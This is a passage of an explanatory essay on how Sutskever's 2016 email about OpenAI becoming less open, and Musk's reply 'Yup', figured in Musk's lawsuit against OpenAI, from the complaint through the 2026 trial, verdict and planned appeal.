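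Sutskever may have changed his mind about the early publications, regretting that they helped companies OpenAI was now competing with. More probably, "we" meant OpenAI as the public knew it, the lab whose co-chair, Altman, had promised that even superhuman AI would be open source. The rest of Sutskever's answer fits this reading better because it is about releasing AGI, not the early papers. He had privately rejected Altman's promise within weeks, so on this reading the mistake he admitted was more Altman's than his own.

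By 2023, Sutskever's view of the danger had changed more than his conclusion. His 2016 argument depended on a hard takeoff, but he now expected models to reach a point where it would be "quite easy, if one wanted, to cause a great deal of harm" with them. That could happen even if AI improves slowly. Competition, which he had mentioned in 2016 only in connection with hiring, had become the more important reason for keeping the science secret.

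## How the email was published and used in Musk's lawsuit

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and OpenAI in a California state court on 29 February 2024, almost a year after OpenAI released GPT-4 and kept most of the science secret. He based his case on what he called the Founding Agreement, which he said he had made with Altman and Brockman in 2015.

### What Musk said OpenAI had promised

In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) alleged that the founders had agreed to develop AGI as a non-profit, for the benefit of humanity. He said they had also agreed to make the lab's work open source, with an exception only for "countervailing safety considerations", and not to hide its technology for commercial gain.

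So Musk did not claim that OpenAI had promised to publish everything. He repeated the safety exception each time he set out the terms. Fortune (2024) left out that exception the day after he sued, summarising the promise as making the code public instead of keeping it closed for a private company's gain.

Musk attached no signed contract to his complaint. His main evidence for the open-source promise was the loosely worded line about open source in OpenAI's certificate of incorporation. He also cited Altman's June 2015 plan, to which he had replied "Agree on all". In the body of the complaint, his lawyers quoted that plan without Altman's proposal for an ongoing conversation about what to open-source.

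According to Musk, OpenAI kept the promise for years, eventually releasing GPT-2 in full and describing GPT-3 in a detailed paper. He said OpenAI broke it with GPT-4, whose technical details it kept secret. He alleged "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes but can't yet prove, that this secrecy was "primarily driven by commercial considerations, not safety". The open-source part of his case depended on that allegation, because his own version of the promise allowed secrecy for safety.

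He also objected that OpenAI charged people to use GPT-4. That complaint has some merit even if "open" means only sharing the benefits, since some people can't afford to pay.

Two of Musk's requests to the court fit badly with the rest of his case. He asked for an order requiring OpenAI to keep making its research and technology available to the public, but left out the safety exception. He also asked for a ruling that GPT-4 was already AGI, because the licence held by Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, covered only pre-AGI technology. But in 2016 he had replied "Yup" to an email proposing that OpenAI become less open as it got closer to building AI. If GPT-4 was AGI, it was already time for OpenAI to be less open under that proposal. Musk could answer that he had never agreed to Microsoft profiting from the result.

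Musk did not mention the thread of 2 January 2016 in the complaint, although he referred to Hassabis several times. He attributed much of his worry about AI to a 2012 conversation with Hassabis, but left out Hassabis's later warning to him about open-sourcing AI.

### OpenAI's post of 5 March 2024

OpenAI published its reply five days after Musk sued. It listed Brockman, Sutskever, John Schulman, Altman, Wojciech Zaremba and the company itself as authors, so Sutskever had put his name to this use of his own email. Most of the post is about money and control. OpenAI wrote that in late 2017 Musk had wanted majority equity, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive in a for-profit OpenAI, and that he later suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla.

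Near the end of its blog post, OpenAI wrote that "Elon understood the mission did not imply open-sourcing AGI". As evidence, it quoted Sutskever's plan for OpenAI to become less open and Musk's reply, "Yup".

OpenAI's quotation started with Sutskever's second paragraph and stopped before the recruitment clause, so his reasons for both halves of the plan appeared only in the attached emails. Omitting the first paragraph helped OpenAI's case, because without the safety argument Musk seems to have approved of secrecy in general. OpenAI may simply have wanted a short quotation.

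The missing recruitment clause is more awkward for both sides. It makes the founders look calculating, which OpenAI would be unlikely to want to publicise. But OpenAI could also have used the clause in its defence, because Sutskever called sharing everything a "strategy", and people don't usually describe a binding promise that way. Musk could hardly say that the recruitment motive had deceived him, since he had read about it and replied "Yup". A researcher who took a lower salary to work at an open lab would have a stronger grievance.

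Musk responded on X by offering to drop the lawsuit if OpenAI changed its name to ClosedAI. The joke focused on the name, which Sutskever had tried to explain in 2016. Some reporters repeated the shortened quotation, while Kantrowitz used the recruitment clause in the full email to criticize OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers called the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in court, according to Fortune (2024).

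### What "Yup" can prove

Musk replied "Yup" on a Saturday morning, about five minutes after Sutskever wrote. Someone who answers a two-paragraph email that way usually accepts its main point and has no objection they think is worth raising. Sutskever's main point was that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, so the reply is good evidence that Musk agreed.

Musk probably agreed with the safety argument too, since he already thought AI might be the greatest threat to humanity. There is also little reason to doubt that he accepted the point about recruitment. On the day OpenAI launched, he wrote in an email quoted in his complaint that "our most important consideration is recruitment of the best people".

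In the complaint, Musk said that he came up with the name OpenAI and that it reflected the Founding Agreement, including the promise of open source. Three weeks after the launch, Sutskever, the lab's research director, told him that "open" meant something else and that it was fine not to share the science. If Musk thought the name stood for open source, he had reason to object to that definition. His failure to do so is probably OpenAI's best evidence, though he replied within five minutes and may not have considered what the definition implied for the charity's obligations.

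The exchange is weak evidence that the founders changed an existing agreement. Neither Sutskever nor Musk mentioned an agreement, and Altman and Brockman are not known to have replied. The thread is more useful to OpenAI as evidence of what the founders had understood from the start, because Sutskever was writing to the others soon after the launch, before there was a lawsuit to prepare for.

The dates of Musk's donations also help OpenAI. In the complaint, he said he had given more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020, including over $15 million in 2016 and nearly $20 million in 2017. At trial, he put his contributions at $38 million in strictly monetary terms. Nearly all of this must have come after he wrote "Yup". He can still say he gave because OpenAI promised to be open, but by then he had agreed that it would become less open.

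Musk has an answer to this in charity law. Later in the litigation, he relied on a claim that his donations created a charitable trust binding OpenAI to a stated charitable purpose. Such a trust is meant to benefit the public, so a donor generally can't release a charity from its purpose with a casual email. That would protect an open-source commitment if there was one. But to decide whether there was one, a court would have to ask what Musk intended when he gave the money, and his reply to Sutskever is evidence of that.

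The hardest question is whether agreeing to secrecy for safety means agreeing to secrecy for profit. Musk's strongest argument that it doesn't is that Sutskever gave only one reason for becoming less open, the danger that someone would use OpenAI's work to build an unsafe AI. Agreeing with that reason is nearly the same as accepting the safety exception in the complaint, so the thread supports Musk's version of the promise. Competition was one of OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding details of GPT-4, and Sutskever considered it the main one.

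OpenAI can answer that Sutskever's second paragraph is broader than his first. He wrote that "open" meant sharing the benefits and that not sharing the science was "totally OK", without limiting this to dangerous science. If OpenAI never owed anyone its science, a commercial reason was enough to withhold it. OpenAI could add that the commercial and safety reasons overlap, because a rival company with enormous computing power and poor judgement is the sort of builder Sutskever feared.

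Musk has the slightly stronger case on this point. Sutskever made the takeoff argument, then immediately gave his plan to become less open, and defined "open" in the next sentence. The natural reading is that he was explaining why withholding dangerous science would be consistent with the lab's name. He doesn't mention trade secrets, and it is implausible that Musk approved of them in passing.

In its post, OpenAI claimed that Musk knew the mission didn't require open-sourcing AGI, and the thread supports that well. OpenAI did not claim that he had approved of trade secrets. Musk's claim that OpenAI promised not to hide its technology for commercial reasons could also be true, because the post addressed a broader promise than the one in his complaint.

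### From the state court to the trial

Musk withdrew the state lawsuit in June 2024 and brought a larger one in federal court that August. xAI, the AI company he founded in 2023, which makes the chatbot Grok, later joined him as a plaintiff. When he asked for an order to stop OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company, his side presented xAI as proof of his principles. According to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025), they wrote that xAI was started to "effectuate his longstanding commitments to open-source AI".

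Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused the order in March 2025. She wrote that whether a charitable trust existed "remains a toss-up", according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. But she thought the public had a serious interest in what happened to a charity's assets, and Local News Matters reported that she expedited that part of the case.

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the charitable trust claim, and several others, without a trial. She declined in January 2026. Musk said he had given money on two conditions, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a non-profit. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reported that the judge found the evidence unclear. She left the question for trial, so open source was still part of the case when Musk took the witness stand in April 2026.

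### The cross-examination

William Savitt, one of OpenAI's lawyers, questioned Musk about the thread on 30 April. Robertson, covering the trial for The Verge, wrote that Savitt brought up several emails, including the "Yup", in which Musk seemed comfortable discussing what OpenAI would and wouldn't open-source. Robertson's item was headlined *An "ongoing conversation" around open source*, which suggests that Savitt also used Altman's June 2015 plan, which included the line that Musk's lawyers had left out of the body of the complaint.

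Savitt then asked whether xAI had open-sourced its own advanced versions of Grok. "No, but it will," Musk said.

The word "advanced" matters because xAI had already released the weights of two older models, Grok-1 in March 2024 and Grok 2.5 in August 2025. It was releasing models once it had better ones and keeping the best for itself, as a company worried mainly about competition would also do.

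The answer damages the claim Musk's side had made about xAI's purpose, and it makes it a little harder to believe that open source was an essential condition of his gifts. It doesn't show what OpenAI promised in 2015. Musk could run xAI in complete secrecy and still be right that OpenAI broke its promise, particularly since xAI did not start as a charity.

Savitt also asked about a 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing giant AI models, which Musk had signed shortly before he incorporated xAI. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) said Savitt's approach implied that Musk worried more about safety when someone else was in charge.

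Brockman gave similar evidence about openness the following week. He testified that when Musk left OpenAI in 2018 to build AGI at Tesla, Musk told him the work had to be secret because shareholders wouldn't like it, KTVU reported. If so, Musk accepted secrecy for a reason unrelated to safety. But Brockman was recalling a conversation from eight years earlier, and he was a defendant with a stake in OpenAI worth about $30 billion.

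Musk testified that he had given his money, time and reputation because of OpenAI's non-profit and open-source mission. OpenAI's lawyers responded with testimony from Brockman, who said he had never heard Musk attach a condition to a contribution, and from Sam Teller, Musk's former chief of staff, who said in a video deposition that he hadn't heard of any either. Their testimony is evidence against a formal restriction on the gifts, but it is weaker evidence about whether Musk believed what the founders were telling the public.

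### The closing arguments

The lawyers made their closing arguments on 14 May. According to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026), Musk's lawyer Steven Molo argued that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves while failing to open-source their technology or put safety first, as OpenAI's founding charter required. He presumably meant the 2015 certificate, because OpenAI predicted in its 2018 Charter that it would publish less.

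There is some tension in Molo's argument, because a lab that open-sources everything may be putting safety last, as Sutskever had warned. Musk's safety exception resolves this in principle, but a court would then have to work out which of OpenAI's decisions were really about safety.

Sarah Eddy, representing OpenAI, told the jury that no document or witness supported the conditions Musk described. She also asked why he had launched xAI as a for-profit if he really believed that AGI belonged in a non-profit, open-source company. She attributed OpenAI's retreat from open source to its wish not to speed up its competitors. Unless slowing competitors down was itself a safety measure, that defence depends on the broad reading of Sutskever's email, in which OpenAI was never obliged to share its science.

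### The verdict and the planned appeal

On 18 May, the nine jurors took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their finding was advisory, but the judge adopted it at once and dismissed his claims. She said a substantial amount of evidence supported the jury's finding.

The finding left the meaning of the email undecided. On the verdict form, the jurors dealt only with the time limits and never reached the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). They did not say whether a charitable trust had existed or whether open source was one of its terms, so nobody had to decide whether "Yup" had changed those terms.

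The dates also suggest that the jurors were not mainly thinking about open source. KTVU gives the time limits as two to three years. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's details in March 2023, less than a year before Musk first sued, so a complaint about that secrecy alone would be hard to call late. The argument about lateness mostly concerned OpenAI's for-profit plans, which Musk had discussed with the other founders as early as 2017. However, Eddy's argument that any trust had ended in September 2020, when Musk stopped contributing, would also apply to a complaint about GPT-4.

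Musk tried to explain his delay in suing by saying that thinking someone might steal your car isn't the same as someone stealing it. He could make the same argument about openness, since he learned in January 2016 that OpenAI might one day stop sharing its science but had nothing to sue over until it did. The comparison works less well for the email thread than for the for-profit plans, because Musk had replied "Yup" to the idea of OpenAI becoming less open.

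Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him arguing that letting the verdict stand would create a precedent for looting charities. The appeal judges would first have to consider whether he sued in time. If they agreed with the jury that he hadn't, they would not need to interpret the email. Otherwise, they would probably send the case back to the trial court, which would have to decide what the founders had promised about open source.
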